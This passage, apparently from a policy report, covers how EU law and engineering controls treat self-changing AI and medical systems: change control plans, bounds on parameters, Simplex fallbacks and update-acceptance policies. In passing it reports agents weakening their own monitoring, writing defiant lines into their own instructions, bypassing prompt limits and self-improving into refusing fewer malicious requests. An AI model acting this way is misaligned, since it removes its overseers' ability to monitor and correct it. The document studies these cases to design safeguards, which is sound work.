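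An assessor can check a plan like this quite thoroughly because the threshold is a single number. The system catches a deteriorating patient when the patient's predicted risk reaches the threshold. Any risk that reaches 0.35 also reaches 0.30, so raising the threshold can never increase the share of deteriorating patients caught. For a given group of patients, that share is therefore lowest at 0.35, the top of the permitted range. If the system catches 80% of deteriorating patients there, it catches at least 80% at every other permitted setting. The number of alarms is highest at 0.25, the bottom of the range. Testing these two settings covers the whole range, provided that the risk model stays fixed and future patients resemble the test group.

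If a system retrains its model, the assessor has to approve the retraining procedure: which data the system may learn from, which tests each new version must pass, and what score counts as a pass. The assessor can't approve a range of models by testing its two ends, because a model may have millions of weights and there is no largest or smallest version. Two sets of weights that are numerically close can also behave differently on some patients.

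So the quality of the plan depends on which tests its writers thought to include. Shao and colleagues' agent refused far fewer malicious requests with its AFlow workflow. That change would have passed if the plan only required each version to program as well as the previous one, but failed if the plan also required the agent to refuse as many malicious requests as before.

CERRE suggests where a provider might look for changes that affect risk: the model itself; the tools, data sources and system prompts around it; safeguards, such as output filters and safety thresholds; and the way people supervise the system. Supervision goes beyond operational parameters. If a hospital sent the weekly catch rate to an unread mailbox instead of to the specialist nurse who used to check it, no software setting would change, but one of the assumptions behind the approval would no longer hold.

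### When the rules apply, and the guidance that is missing

The AI Act's exception for planned learning has had little practical use so far, because the obligations for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and education. For AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so late technical standards won't automatically delay them.

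The Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus recitals say to judge this by type and model. The Act treats systems intended for public authorities separately, which could matter for a public hospital.

This transitional rule is awkward for systems that learn. Suppose a private hospital bought the invented ward system in 2027. The system's threshold would keep moving every week after August 2028, but this movement is part of the original design, so it would be hard to call it a change of design. The system might keep changing itself for years without coming under the rules on planned changes, though medical device law would still apply to it.

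The standard that providers of medical AI must meet could also change before then. Under the amended Article 2(13), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited where a product law already offers equal or better protection. An assessor needs to know which requirements apply to a system before judging whether a change affects its compliance.

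Providers also need to know how the Commission interprets the definition. The European Commission's *Article 96*, an official copy of the amended provision, requires the Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline for them. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* includes just one date, 1 August 2027, for guidelines on how the Act fits with product law.

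These guidelines do not seem to have appeared by mid-2026. In June, CERRE was still suggesting what they should contain. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, gives publication or consultation dates for several other sets of guidelines but not for these. The page is weak evidence because it also gives no date for the guidelines on prohibited practices, which the Commission has published.

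### How other product rules draw the line

Until the guidelines are published, providers can look to older product law. The Blue Guide's test, as CERRE summarizes it, is whether a change takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or increases risk, and requires new protective measures. Software updates can count as ordinary maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

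The Blue Guide is not binding, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a similar definition into law. The regulation's list of safety components, the parts that protect people from a machine, includes components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A sensor that learns when to stop a robot arm would be an example. The Omnibus amended the Machinery Regulation too, along with the EU's main civil aviation regulation.

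Under Article 2(2), only a short list of the AI Act's articles applies to products covered by the laws in Section B of the Act's Annex I, which include civil aviation laws. Osborne Clarke's text of that list doesn't include Article 43, so a maker of aircraft software can't rely directly on the Act's exception for planned learning and has to find out what aviation law allows.

Cybersecurity law may be the closest guide for agents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does, and the Commission has published draft guidance on applying the definition to software updates. According to CERRE, the draft's criteria are whether an update opens new routes for an attacker, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Under these criteria, an agent that installs a plug-in with access to its owner's email would probably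 be making a substantial modification, even if the plug-in worked perfectly.

Official guidance on software changes to medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant changes, with a flowchart for deciding between them. CERRE would like similar lists under the AI Act. These would help a provider that releases a few updates a year and has staff to discuss each one. A system that changes itself overnight needs criteria its software can check, such as the quantitative thresholds CERRE suggests where feasible.

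### How wide the permitted range should be

A provider that wants to avoid reassessment has an incentive to ask for a wide range. Suppose the ward system's plan allowed any threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 and required only that alarms remain "manageable". At 0.95 the system would hardly ever sound an alert, but every change leading to that setting would count as planned. The assessor would have approved all of these changes without learning much about any version of the system.

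A range can also be too narrow to be useful. If the plan allowed thresholds from 0.29 to 0.31, one busy week could push the threshold to its limit. In a three-week influenza outbreak, the threshold would need to go to 0.33. The provider would have to either leave nurses with too many alarms or request a new assessment in the second week, and the outbreak might well be over before the assessor replied.

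In theory, requiring evidence keeps plans from growing too wide, because a wider range needs more of it. The provider of the ward system can ask for thresholds up to 0.95, but then it has to show that the system still catches 80% of deteriorating patients at 0.95, which it won't be able to do. This only works if the plan includes a firm limit on behaviour and the assessor insists on seeing the evidence. The AI Act lets some providers assess their own systems, and they may not be very demanding.

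A broad plan also requires the provider to pay for extensive testing before the first sale. If the plan is narrow, the cost comes later and may fall on a customer that wants to adjust the product, which is why CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice.

CERRE's hiring example shows how hard intermediate cases can be to classify. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Later, its personnel department uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks these changes would probably be a substantial modification unless the original assessment had anticipated them. It is less sure about a retailer that uses the unchanged software for all its vacancies, from cashier to finance director. Both uses are recruitment,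 but the provider has only assessed how the system ranks entry-level applicants.

Routine retraining on the latest year of applications is difficult for another reason. It uses the same kind of data for the same purpose, but accuracy may shift slightly between demographic groups. A plan that allowed "annual retraining on new applications" would permit the retraining whatever its effect on those groups. A safer plan would allow it only if the differences in accuracy between groups stay below a stated figure.

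CERRE warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their products for fear of new paperwork, and recommends generally excluding routine changes. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of papers, and they have an interest in updating their software freely. The argument still has some merit, because a provider that postpones a useful correction to avoid an assessment may also harm patients.

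CERRE also recognizes the danger of letting small changes through, and suggests checking periodically whether a series of them has added up to a substantial modification. Such a check might be needed if, for example, a plan let each update lower the ward system's catch rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. Six updates could then lower the rate from 85% to 79%, even though each one complied with the plan.

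A simpler solution in this case is for the plan to compare each version with the baseline and set a floor of 80%, which the sixth update would fail. The periodic check is more valuable for effects that nobody set a limit on. For example, the ward system could keep an overall catch rate of 83% for two years while gradually getting worse at spotting deterioration in patients with kidney disease. An assessor who took a fresh look might notice, though CERRE acknowledges that such checks would add to the burden on providers.

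Experiments are another difficulty for learning systems. A hospital might want the ward system to try a threshold of 0.29 on half its beds and 0.31 on the other half to see which works better. CERRE points out that when a company tests a new version inside a product already on sale, a regulator could regard this either as research or as deploying a modified system. The Act's exemption for research before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Tests of high-risk systems on real people are allowed under separate rules, which require a testing plan, registration, informed consent and other safeguards. Both of the ward's thresholds lie within the approved range, so the question of modification hardly arises, but it would if the hospital wanted to try 0.40.

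### An approved update that makes another system worse

Even a well-drawn plan covers just one product. CERRE's hospital case shows what can happen when several approved products depend on one another.

Two of the hospital's four systems appeared earlier. One grades patients' risk before surgery, and the other monitors patients on the ward and sets tighter alert thresholds for those graded high-risk. A third system suggests anaesthetic doses in the operating room, with more cautious doses for high-risk patients. The fourth uses the ward monitor's estimates to help allocate intensive care beds and plan discharges. Each system comes from a different vendor, has passed its own assessment and works acceptably by itself.

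A change control plan covers the recalibration that makes the grading system more accurate for elderly patients, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia system and the ward monitor may now receive grades outside the range their makers tested, and may perform worse.

Better information could make a system worse, as in this invented example. Suppose that of 1,000 surgical patients, 100 deteriorate on the ward, and the monitor catches 85 of them. The old grading system exaggerated the risk to older people and graded 200 of them high-risk when they should have been low-risk. Only 16 of these 200 deteriorate, or 8%, compared with the average of 10%. Because the monitor applies its tight thresholds to all 200, it catches 15 of the 16.

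The recalibrated system correctly grades these 200 patients low-risk, so the monitor switches them to its looser thresholds and now catches only 9 of the 16 who deteriorate. Across the ward, it catches 79 of the 100 deteriorating patients instead of 85. If its approval required 80%, as the invented ward system's does, it would no longer meet the requirement. The other 184 older patients may set off fewer false alarms, but no one weighed that benefit against the six extra missed cases. The monitor's earlier performance depended on the grading system's mistake, and its makers may not have known.

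It is hard to say where, in legal terms, the modification occurred. The provider planned the change to the grading system and covered it in its assessment. Neither the monitor nor its general purpose has changed. The four systems together are riskier than before, but nobody had ever assessed them together. CERRE leaves open where to locate the modification and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that linked their products.

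One option would be to treat the linked systems as a single AI system. The approval would then match what patients experience. But someone, presumably the hospital, would have to assess the whole combination and reassess it whenever any vendor made an important change, and few hospitals have the staff to do that.

Each approval could also be more specific about its inputs. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies, so the monitor's provider could state that it had validated the product with grades from a particular version of the grading system. Using a new version would fall outside those conditions, giving the hospital a reason to hold back the update until someone had checked it. This only helps if the hospital hears about the update in time, and CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies in a chain should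 tell one another about modifications.

In this example, the check would be fairly simple. The hospital could give last year's patients their new grades and run the monitor on the stored data, which would reveal the 79% catch rate before the update reached any patients. Neither vendor can easily do this alone, because the grading company doesn't have the monitor and the monitor company doesn't have the new grades. The plan for the grading system could require its provider to supply new grades for such a trial before release. That would make the plan slower and more expensive, but it would address a risk that testing the grading system alone can't reveal.

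### What a certificate can promise about a changing system

A certificate normally shows customers that an independent assessor examined a product and found that it met certain requirements. If the product keeps changing, it is less clear how long that finding remains true.

Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts in 2022 for *AI Impermanence*. The experts said AI systems change by accident, through updates and by design. A learning system changes by design, so the assessor knows to expect changes, but it can be hard to separate the desired ones from the undesired ones. Continuous assessment is the obvious remedy, but it is possible only to a limited extent.

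These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often certificates fail. Only four of the 26 interviewees were assessors or auditors, and the interviews took place before the AI Act became law.

Two cases in the paper show the damage that can follow when a model fails to keep up with a changing world. The grocery delivery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had suddenly changed what people bought. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after an algorithm overestimated the value of houses it was buying, and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. Limits on what the models could change about themselves would not have prevented the damage, and systems that adapted faster might have done better. Forbidding a system to change itself therefore does not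 guarantee that its certificate stays valid.

Brecker and colleagues describe several ways assessors have tried to handle systems that change after assessment. Early methods assumed that neither the model nor the data would change, which is rarely realistic. Some assessors instead record the conditions of the assessment in detail and require a new one whenever those conditions change. Others test the system under many conditions, including simulated dangerous ones, to learn in advance how it might respond. Approving a range of changes combines parts of the last two approaches, since the assessor tests more than the current version and a new assessment is needed only outside the tested range.

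The certificate then covers the first version and the plan for changing it. It also depends on the provider following that plan for years after the assessment, so the product's safety depends partly on how the company is run. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286:2026, a European standard on quality management, is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the quality management duties in Article 17. The presumption doesn't extend to the Act's other requirements, so a provider can follow the standard and still have a bad plan for changing its system.

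### Agents with no approved starting point

All these arrangements compare a changed system with the version that was assessed. Many agents have no assessed version, because they run on general-purpose AI that nobody has put through a conformity assessment for a particular use. CERRE observes that such a system has no initial assessment in which a change could have been "foreseen or planned", so the rules on substantial modification don't fit it well.

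The Act does have a rule for general-purpose systems that someone puts to a high-risk use. If a company uses a chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to get it assessed. The company chose the new purpose, so it is clear when the duty begins.

It is less clear which changes to approve in advance when an agent changes its own behaviour. For example, an office assistant asked to keep a manager's inbox tidy could begin by summarising job applications, then save a note that the manager opens those from experienced candidates first. A few weeks later, it could write a small tool that ranks applications by experience, and the manager could start reading only the top ten. The assistant would then be doing much the same work as a high-risk recruitment system, although no one had decided to use it as one.

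CERRE says the current rule works poorly when a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks the Commission for guidance. A deployer could avoid some of the difficulty by writing down at the start what the agent is for and which changes it may make to itself. The office could allow the assistant to save notes about the manager's preferences but not to rank people. This record would have no special status under the AI Act, but it would give the office a baseline for judging later changes and a reason to stop the assistant when it wrote the ranking tool.

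## Limits built into the system

An office can tell its assistant not to rank job applicants, but the assistant can still build a ranking tool, and the rule helps only if someone notices the violation. The ward alert system's approval document has the same weakness, because it can't stop a faulty routine from setting the threshold to 0.60. To make a limit hold, engineers have to put it in a part of the system that the self-changing part cannot alter or bypass.

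### Bounds on a setting and on its speed

A few lines of code can enforce the ward system's permitted range. They sit between the routine that proposes a new threshold and the component that uses it, and they limit first the step and then the result:

step = proposed threshold − current threshold, cut to between −0.01 and +0.01

new threshold = current threshold + step, cut to between 0.25 and 0.35

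Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and the routine misreads a week of alarms and proposes 0.60. The code allows a change of only 0.01, so the new threshold is 0.31. If the threshold is already 0.35, any proposal to raise it has no effect.

To enforce the limit on speed, the code should also store the time of the last change and refuse another for seven days. Otherwise, if a software fault restarted the weekly routine every hour, the threshold could climb from 0.30 to 0.35 in five hours instead of five weeks, and each step would pass the check.

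Limiting how fast the threshold can move also slows the system's corrections. After an outbreak, the threshold would take five weeks to return from 0.35 to 0.30 unless a person reset it. Designers could let it fall faster than it rises, because lowering it never causes the system to miss more patients, but nurses might then get a sudden burst of alarms.

Bounds like these suit numbers. Code can limit the length of an agent's self-description file, but "Don't stand down" is only three words long.

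### A brain implant that adjusts its own stimulation

Some people with Parkinson's disease have an implant that changes one of its own settings. The implant, a deep brain stimulator, sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to ease symptoms such as stiffness and slow movement. An adaptive stimulator records nearby brain activity and adjusts the amplitude, or strength, of the pulses in response, whereas continuous stimulation doesn't respond to changes in the patient's condition.

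The clinician chooses the brain signal that the device follows and sets the thresholds for it. The signal is often beta activity, a rhythm that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a dual-threshold mode, in which stimulation increases when the signal rises above an upper bound, decreases when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise holds steady. In both this mode and the single-threshold mode, the device changes only the amplitude of stimulation and not the rule the clinician set, so it is much easier to bound than a model that retrains itself.

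The pivotal trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already stable on continuous stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) gives the results for 40 people in dual-threshold mode and 35 in single-threshold mode. The main measure was "on" time, the hours in a day when symptoms were well controlled, without troublesome involuntary movements. Participants met the goal if they lost less than two hours of this time per day compared with continuous stimulation, and at least half had to meet it for the trial to succeed. In dual-threshold mode, 91% met the goal, as did 79% in single-threshold mode.

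The main result is that most participants did not get much worse, and the researchers chose the two-hour cut-off after the fact. There are also signs of a benefit. Medtronic, which makes the device, reports average gains of 1.3 hours a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 in single-threshold mode. However, participants knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and they recorded their own symptoms.

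The percentages also leave out people for whom the device didn't work. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, a review of the obstacles to wider use, points out that the analysis excluded 23 of the 68 people enrolled (33.8%) because they could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor. Only 30 tolerated both modes.

The trial's safety results are more reassuring. All but one of the side effects from stimulation cleared up while clinicians were still setting up and adjusting the device, and there were no serious problems with the device itself during the ten months of long-term follow-up. These results support the safety of a self-adjusting device that clinicians have tuned to each patient, but they provide little evidence about a device that chooses its own thresholds.

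Good thresholds don't help if the device misreads the signal. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes programming a commercial version for eight patients and dealing with cases in which the device adapted wrongly because of artefacts, recorded signals that don't reflect the brain activity it is meant to follow. A limit on amplitude would restrict the effect of such an error, but the patient could still get the wrong stimulation within the limit.

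### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. The third one built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96, which adjusted its own *gains*. A gain determines how far the control surfaces move in response to a given error in the aircraft's motion. The surfaces have to move farther in thin air than in thick air, so no single gain suits a whole flight. The MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could and lowered them when it detected signs of instability. On the other two aircraft, the pilot selected the gains.

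*The X-15 3-65 Accident* reports that Major Michael Adams lost control of his X-15 at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5 on 15 November 1967, during the aircraft's 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, sparking in the motor of a newly installed experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, but ground controllers kept telling Adams that he looked good. Almost four minutes into the flight, he reported a spin.

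The aircraft came out of the spin half a minute later, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth across their full range at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up within 17 seconds, and Adams died.

The control surfaces had hard limits on their position and speed, and they exceeded neither while making the movements that produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Limiting their speed can even contribute to an oscillation, because a late correction may push the aircraft the wrong way. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* records that such speed limits had already caused trouble before the MH-96 flew.

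Adaptation was not the only cause of the accident. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started it, and that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting when the first malfunctions appeared. The spin also came before the oscillation. But they attribute the final destruction to the MH-96, which had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. That part of the accident was a failure within the system's design, since the gain could become dangerous without leaving its allowed range.

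*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is a reason not to generalise too much from it, although few crewed vehicles may have had such a system.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Adams was supposed to turn off the MH-96 when he switched to manual control with his left-hand stick, about a minute before he reported the spin, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that turning it off would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also note that his workload was extremely high by then, so the safeguard depended on a pilot who had little attention to spare for it.

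In the *Simplex* design, a complex controller does the everyday work while a software monitor checks the system's behaviour. If the behaviour approaches the edge of a safe region, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have thoroughly verified. Aviation engineers use the broader term *runtime assurance* for checking a system's behaviour during operation and intervening when necessary. Simplex suits systems that change themselves because engineers do not have to verify every version of the complex controller. They only have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, none of which changes.

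The monitor has to intervene while the simple backup controller can still recover. For example, a delivery drone might be flying at 10 metres per second towards a fence it must not cross. If the switch to the backup controller takes half a second, and that controller can slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second, the drone covers 5 metres during the switch and another 10 while braking (10² ÷ (2 × 5)). The monitor therefore has to intervene at least 15 metres from the fence.

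The monitor also needs reliable information. When the X-15-3's flight data computer malfunctioned, the pilot had no backup source of information at high altitude. A monitor that relied on the same computer could have switched at the wrong time or not at all.

On the ward, the backup might be the approved threshold of 0.30, or a points score that nurses can work out by hand from a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The monitor could switch to it if the risk model stopped receiving data or gave every patient the same estimate. A safe region is harder to define for missed patients than for a drone flying near a fence, because the drone's distance from the fence can be measured at any moment, but a missed patient can't be identified until they deteriorate.

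### Limits on a single learning step

Engineers can also limit how much a system's behaviour changes each time it retrains its model. Suppose the provider of the ward system runs each new version of the model on the records of the same 1,000 past patients before putting it into use. If any patient's estimated risk has changed by more than 0.02, the software shrinks the update or discards it.

This limit would slow the version of the ward system that retrains every week, in which the model wrongly lowered an estimated risk from 0.40 to 0.10 because of the effects of early treatment. The estimate would fall to 0.38 in the first week and 0.30 by the fifth, and alerts would stop in the sixth, at 0.28. The hospital would gain five weeks to notice the error, but the model would still end up wrong.

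A limit on the total distance from the baseline would stop the decline. If no estimate could differ from the approved model's by more than 0.05, this one would stay at 0.35 and the alerts would continue. But the same limit would block a correct revision if, for example, a new drug had made these patients safer.

For models that choose among many possible outputs, such as the next word in a sentence, researchers often measure change with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It compares the old probability of each output (p) with the new one (q) and adds up the results:

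D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

D is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows faster than the change. If a patient's risk of deteriorating goes from 0.30 to 0.31, D is about 0.0002. If it goes from 0.30 to 0.40, the change is ten times as large, but D is about 0.022, or some 90 times as large. A cap on D therefore allows many small adjustments but few large ones. Researchers call the region inside such a cap a *trust region*.

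An average can hide a serious change for a few patients. Moving one patient from 0.40 to 0.10 gives a D of about 0.31. If ten of the 1,000 reference patients changed this much and the others didn't change, the average would be about 0.003. A cap of 0.005 on the average would allow the update even though ten patients would have lost their alerts.

The reference cases matter as much as the cap. In Shao and colleagues' own run of Absolute-Zero, the share of safe answers declined gradually over 200 training steps, so a cap on the change in each step might have allowed every step. A cap on the total distance from the original model would have had a better chance of stopping the decline, provided the reference cases included harmful requests as well as coding problems. An agent with a memory has to answer the reference cases with its memory loaded.

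Even a small step can be a bad one, so whoever runs the system still needs statistical tests of each update.

### Keeping the limits out of the system's reach

The limits of 0.25 and 0.35 are operational parameters too. If the ward system's routine can edit the file that contains them, a fault in the routine can change the limits along with the threshold. The hospital could prevent this by running the routine under an account that can change the threshold but only read everything else. Changing the limits, the monitor, or the routine's own code would require a different account, with credentials that the routine never holds.

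Agents make this separation harder because people often run them under their own accounts, which lets the agent change whatever its owner can. Telling the agent not to touch certain files is a weak substitute. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives advice on OpenClaw, the program that MJ Rathbun ran on, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA warns there that an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in its prompt, and the framework recommends blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it.

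One of the framework's case studies describes limits enforced by hardware. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent could miscalculate a salary or follow an attacker's instructions, but it could not raise its own transfer limit. This is the company's own description. A wrong salary within the limit would presumably still go through.

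An agent may also be able to get around write protection. If it can't edit its instructions, it may still save a memory that contradicts them or start a second agent with different instructions. The people who set up its account have to consider what the agent can create or launch, as well as which files it can edit.

### Which changes an agent should ask about

Locking every setting would stop an agent from adapting, so the agent needs to be able to propose some changes for a person to approve. Official guidance only partly helps in deciding which changes to handle this way.

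The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies now have to call "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed use cases, and names model weights and configuration settings as components to protect. It does not specify which of an agent's settings should need human approval. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* reports that another NIST project, on identifying agents and authorising their actions, was at the concept stage in early 2026.

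IMDA's advice is more specific, but it is organized by action rather than by setting. It recommends human approval for high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible ones such as making payments, and unusual ones such as opening a database outside the agent's work. The table applies this advice to an agent's own settings, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Setting | Relevant advice from IMDA | If the agent wants to change it |
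|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Give the minimum, for a limited time, and never more than the authorising person has | A person with those permissions must approve |
| Tool list | Connect only to trusted tool servers on an approved list | A person must approve each addition |
| Instructions | Define which changes trigger a review | A person must approve any change to role or rules |
| Monitoring settings | Log all actions and make them attributable | The agent gets no write access |
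| Memory | Limit the memory that agents share | The agent may save routine notes without asking |
| Weights | Use version control and review changes | A person must approve each version before it goes live |

The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring show why the rule for monitoring settings is strict. The lenient rule for memory is a compromise. Memory can cause failures, as it did in Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, but an employee who had to approve every note would soon approve them all without reading them.

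Companies have set similar limits in their own products, according to the case studies in IMDA's framework. Dayos, a business software company, lets an agent handle simple IT requests such as password resets, which are 60% of the total. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions. Although these changes affect the company's systems rather than the agent itself, the reasons for not letting an agent change other people's permissions apply even more strongly to its own.

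Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, asks for approval before it edits a file, and the approval expires at the end of the session. The agent MJ Rathbun may have written the combative lines in its own self-description file. If it did, a similar approval requirement would at least have given its operator a chance to see them before they took effect.

The operator might still have approved the agent's requests without much thought. IMDA's framework suggests checking for this by tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that the requests are sensible or that nobody reads them. The framework also recommends refusing an action by default when no one is available to approve it.

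### When the threshold is in range but the patients have changed

A limit can be well protected and still restrict the wrong thing. Suppose the ward system's threshold has been at 0.33 for some time, well within its range. The hospital then opens a heart clinic, and the ward receives more patients who take beta blockers. These drugs slow the heart, so a racing pulse is a less reliable warning sign in these patients. At 0.33, the system therefore catches 70% of those who deteriorate, compared with 85% among other patients.

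The table shows what happens to 200 deteriorating patients before and after the clinic opens.

| Deteriorating patients | Caught at 0.30 | Caught at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Before: 40 on beta blockers, 160 others | 170 (85%) | 164 (82%) |
| After: 80 on beta blockers, 120 others | 165 (82.5%) | 158 (79%) |

At 0.33, the catch rate falls from 82% to 79%, below the 80% that the approval requires. The threshold has not changed, so no bound on it would have been triggered, however well enforced. The system is also no worse at recognising deterioration in either group.

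Returning to the approved setting of 0.30 would bring the rate back to 82.5%, so that setting would work as a fallback here. It would stop working if the share of deteriorating patients taking beta blockers rose above 60%, because the system would then catch fewer than 80% of all deteriorating patients even at 0.30.

The approval also limits the catch rate, but software can't enforce a limit on behaviour the way it enforces one on a parameter. It can reject a threshold of 0.36 before any patient is affected, whereas a catch rate of 79% becomes apparent only after patients have deteriorated without an alert.

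The hospital knows on admission who takes beta blockers, so the provider could set a threshold for their share of the ward and have the system return to 0.30, or alert a person, when the share exceeds it. This would give an earlier warning, but only if someone had thought of beta blockers in advance. For causes that nobody foresaw, the hospital has to count missed patients, and at four deteriorating patients a week it would take almost a year to observe 200.

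## Testing each change before it takes effect

Before putting an update to the ward alert system into use, the hospital can run it on the records of past patients to check whether it makes the system worse, and adopt it only if the results are good enough. This check, called the *acceptance test*, matters most for the version of the system that retrains its risk model every week, because nobody can tell by reading a new set of weights what it will do.

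### One update, step by step

1. The system proposes an update, and the testing software freezes it so that nothing can alter it during the test.
2. The software runs the current version and the update on the same *held-out* records, which neither version has learned from.
3. It compares the results using a rule that someone fixed in advance, for example that the update must catch at least 80% of the patients who deteriorated.
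4. If the update passes, it replaces the current version. Otherwise the current version stays.
5. The software records the result, even when the update fails.

Chance makes the third step harder than it looks. Suppose the held-out records include 200 patients who deteriorated. An update that would catch only 79% of such patients in the long run still has about a 40% chance of catching at least 160 of these 200, which is enough to pass.

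The provider could raise the pass mark to 170 of the 200. An update with a true catch rate of 80% would then have less than a 5% chance of passing, but an update that matched the approved version's 85% would fail almost half the time. With 1,000 deteriorating patients, a pass mark of 822 would give the same protection, and the 85% update would almost always pass. At four deteriorating patients a week, one ward would need nearly five years to supply that many, so the provider would have to pool records from several hospitals.

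### Ten updates that all pass

Suppose the rule lets each update lower the catch rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version, as in the earlier example of a change control plan. This allows updates with other benefits, such as fewer false alarms, but ten accepted updates could lower the catch rate from 85% to 75%. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be not much worse than the previous one.

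Testing each update against the original baseline would stop this decline at the 80% floor, but it wouldn't protect improvements made since approval. If an early update raised the catch rate to 90%, later ones could lower it to 80% and still pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, used simulations to compare six policies for accepting updates to a hypothetical device that classified patients as having a condition or not. They measured the device's sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it correctly clears). In their tests, an update was acceptable if neither measure was more than five percentage points worse and at least one was better.

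In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs.

| Policy | When it accepts an update | Sensitivity after slow decline | Sensitivity after ups and downs |
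|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Always | Device became useless | 71.1% |
| Reset | It passes against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | It passes against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | It passes against every approved version, with a limit on the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As for BAC, but with a limit that depends on progress | 77.7% | 79.9% |

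Under the Reset policy, which tests each update only against the latest version, the device accepted about nine updates in the first simulation and ended up 7.3 points less sensitive than if it had never changed. The Baseline policy prevented most of that loss. But Baseline did badly in the second simulation, accepting over 40 updates, many of them worse than earlier versions. Reset did slightly better there than any other policy, so testing only against the latest version isn't always a mistake. The first simulation was also designed to cause bio-creep, and a real manufacturer is unlikely to propose only bad updates.

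The last two policies control error rates over a window of 15 rounds. BAC stands for *bad approval count*. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Feng and colleagues set the limit at an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window.

BABR, short for *bad approval and benchmark ratios*, allows more errors when the device is making real progress. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new *benchmarks*, which are approved versions that have also been shown to be better than the previous benchmark. The researchers count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models.

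This protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 77.1% under Reset, 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC. The policies also control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, BAC averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a device that never updated. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses this problem.

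### Why repeated testing lets worthless changes through

Even a careful test sometimes accepts a change that does nothing. If each test has a probability α of accepting a worthless change, and the tests are independent, the probability of accepting at least one in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

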